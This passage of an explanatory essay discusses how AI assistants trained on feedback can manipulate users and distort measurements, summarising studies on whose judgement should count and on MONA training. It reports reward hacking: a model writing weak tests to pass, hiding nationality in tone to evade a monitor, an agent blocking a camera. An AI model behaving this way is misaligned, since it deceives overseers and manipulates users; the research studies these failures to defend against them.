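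All of these users were simulated, and the team deliberately built a setting in which changing preferences would be rewarded. The recommenders in the table were also trained and evaluated with full access to the users' true dynamics. When the team trained recommenders on the learned user model instead, the model's estimate of the ordinary recommender's total score was 7.17, while the true score was 3.36. The estimate for the penalised recommender was nearly right, at 15.15 against 15.52. The estimates still ranked the two correctly, but they were least accurate for the ordinary recommender, whose behaviour a developer would most need to catch.

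The penalty applies to any departure from the baselines, including one the user would welcome. For example, a person who comes to enjoy exercise has changed their preferences, so the penalty would give an assistant less reason to help them do so. It is also unclear what should replace random recommendations as the baseline for a chat assistant, since random advice could do harm.

### Which version of the person should judge

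Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask whose judgement should count when a system can change the person who judges it. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries than when it keeps encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

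The paper treats a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as a state that the system can change, and gives each state its own reward function. It compares eight criteria for good behaviour and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or prevents too much useful influence.

| Whose judgement counts | Main trouble |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
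| The person at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | It may lock in old views, or make the person miserable for the sake of an old ambition |
| The person as they would have become without the system | It doesn't credit the system for helping people change for the better |
| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | Often the system can do almost nothing |
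| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One version that the designers consider right | The designers have to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must find the result at least as good as having no system | Often only inaction qualifies |

The third row includes a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his starting preferences encourages him to become one, and then keeps encouraging him no matter how unhappy he is.

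A wellbeing survey after two months comes closest to judging outcomes by the preferences the person has at the end. Carroll and colleagues consider this even more permissive than judging each moment by the preferences held at that moment. Under this criterion, even a system that plans only one step ahead has an incentive to convert Bob. Waiting longer before asking helped in the example of the new smokers because they eventually regretted smoking. It wouldn't help with Alice, and it would give the assistant more time to change her mind.

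The company could instead ask users to write down their goals at the start and judge the results by those goals. That would protect Alice from the assistant's reassurance, but it would also hold her to her old diet if she later had good reasons to abandon it.

Several of the criteria depend on what would happen if the system did nothing. Inaction is hard to define for an assistant that someone has talked to every day for a year, because its sudden silence would also affect them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend more caution in such cases. They remain cautiously optimistic because people generally help one another acceptably without having settled the theory.

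### Rewarding steps by their expected value

In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) have an overseer judge each step before its results are known, which avoids the problem of judging results. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an early step if high rewards follow later, whereas MONA reinforces each step only for its own immediate reward, which includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

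The team compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task, then wrote code and had to run it against those tests. A second language model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the team had kept out of training. Training with MONA produced better code, though the reward was lower.

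In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never penalised this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could have without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

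The third setting was a small grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected the box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice, while the MONA agent did not.

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate in the loan task with the result obtained when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The model being trained could not rely on its future self, but it learned to influence the fixed copy through the tone of the rewritten application, and nationality again affected the decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should not depend on real consequences, and they criticise feedback given with hindsight, such as that used by Liang and colleagues, for this reason.

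The two sets of results are compatible because the shopping chatbot's words could not change the television's resolution, whereas the fixed copy read and acted on what the other model had written. Hindsight is safer when the process that produces the outcome doesn't respond to the system's output. Wellbeing does not meet this condition, because the user reads everything the assistant writes.

However, MONA goes back to rewarding approval, which has the problems that rewarding outcomes was supposed to solve. Farquhar and colleagues say that it cannot prevent sycophancy within a single reply. It could remove the incentive to make a user dependent over several weeks and exploit that dependence later, but the agent would still have an incentive to flatter the overseer now. MONA may also prevent the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For the systems of early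 2025, the team recommended better monitoring instead.

### Measurements that are harder to distort

Better measurement can undermine particular premises of the argument, even without a general definition of good influence.

Randomised comparison groups make harm easier to notice. People often turn to an assistant when life is going badly, and some would recover without it. Suppose that users' average rating rises from 4 to 6 over two months. If the average among applicants randomly chosen to wait rose from 4 to 5.7, the assistant would have added only 0.3 points. The comparison wouldn't show whether those 0.3 points came from better sleep or lower expectations, because the assistant could have caused either. Measuring sleep in both groups would help distinguish these explanations.

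In the study by Liang and colleagues, people who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot had talked someone out of a good purchase, the second rating would not have reflected that. A company that copies this design should also tell people about the options they turned down.

Counting everyone who started, including those who leave, prevents an assistant from raising its score by driving unhappy users away. In the earlier example, 15 of 100 users left and the average among the rest was 6.76. If the company couldn't reach the 15, it could still bound the average for all 100 by assuming that those who left would all have given the lowest rating or all the highest. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average would then be between 5.9 and 7.25. The average before the update was 6.2, which falls within that range, so the company couldn't justify claiming an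 improvement. It would have to find some of the people who left, preferably through a survey firm that doesn't depend on the assistant to contact them.

A system has less influence over the measurement when it cannot reach the raters or surveys. The company can keep the assistant away from the survey database and hide the survey date, so that it cannot edit answers or cheer users up on the morning of the survey. It can also ask a user's partner how the user is doing, or use a sleep tracker, whose readings don't rise just because the assistant has lowered the user's expectations. But the partner may hear the assistant's view of events from the user. As the loan experiment showed, keeping a judge's settings fixed is not enough if the judge still reads what the system writes. The measurements that are hardest to reach also tend to be narrow. An assistant that optimised for hours of sleep, for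 example, might advise a new parent to ignore the baby.

The company can also keep some outcomes purely for audit. Because the reward doesn't depend on these outcomes, training gives the assistant no direct incentive to distort them. They also make it more likely that somebody will notice if the assistant distorts the others. In the programming experiment, for example, the ordinary model looked better when judged by its reward, and only the tests kept out of training showed that its code was worse.

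An audit works best if it measures a different kind of thing from the reward. If both are surveys of the same users, both scores could rise because the users expect less. The company also has to avoid using the audit to choose between versions.

Even a good audit may miss harm to a small group if it looks only at averages. Suppose an assistant lowers wellbeing by 2 points on a ten-point scale for 2% of its users and leaves everyone else unaffected. The overall average falls by 0.04. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the company would need about 20,000 answers from users and as many from a comparison group before the difference equalled two standard errors. If the company already knew who the vulnerable people were and surveyed only them, about eight in each group would be enough.
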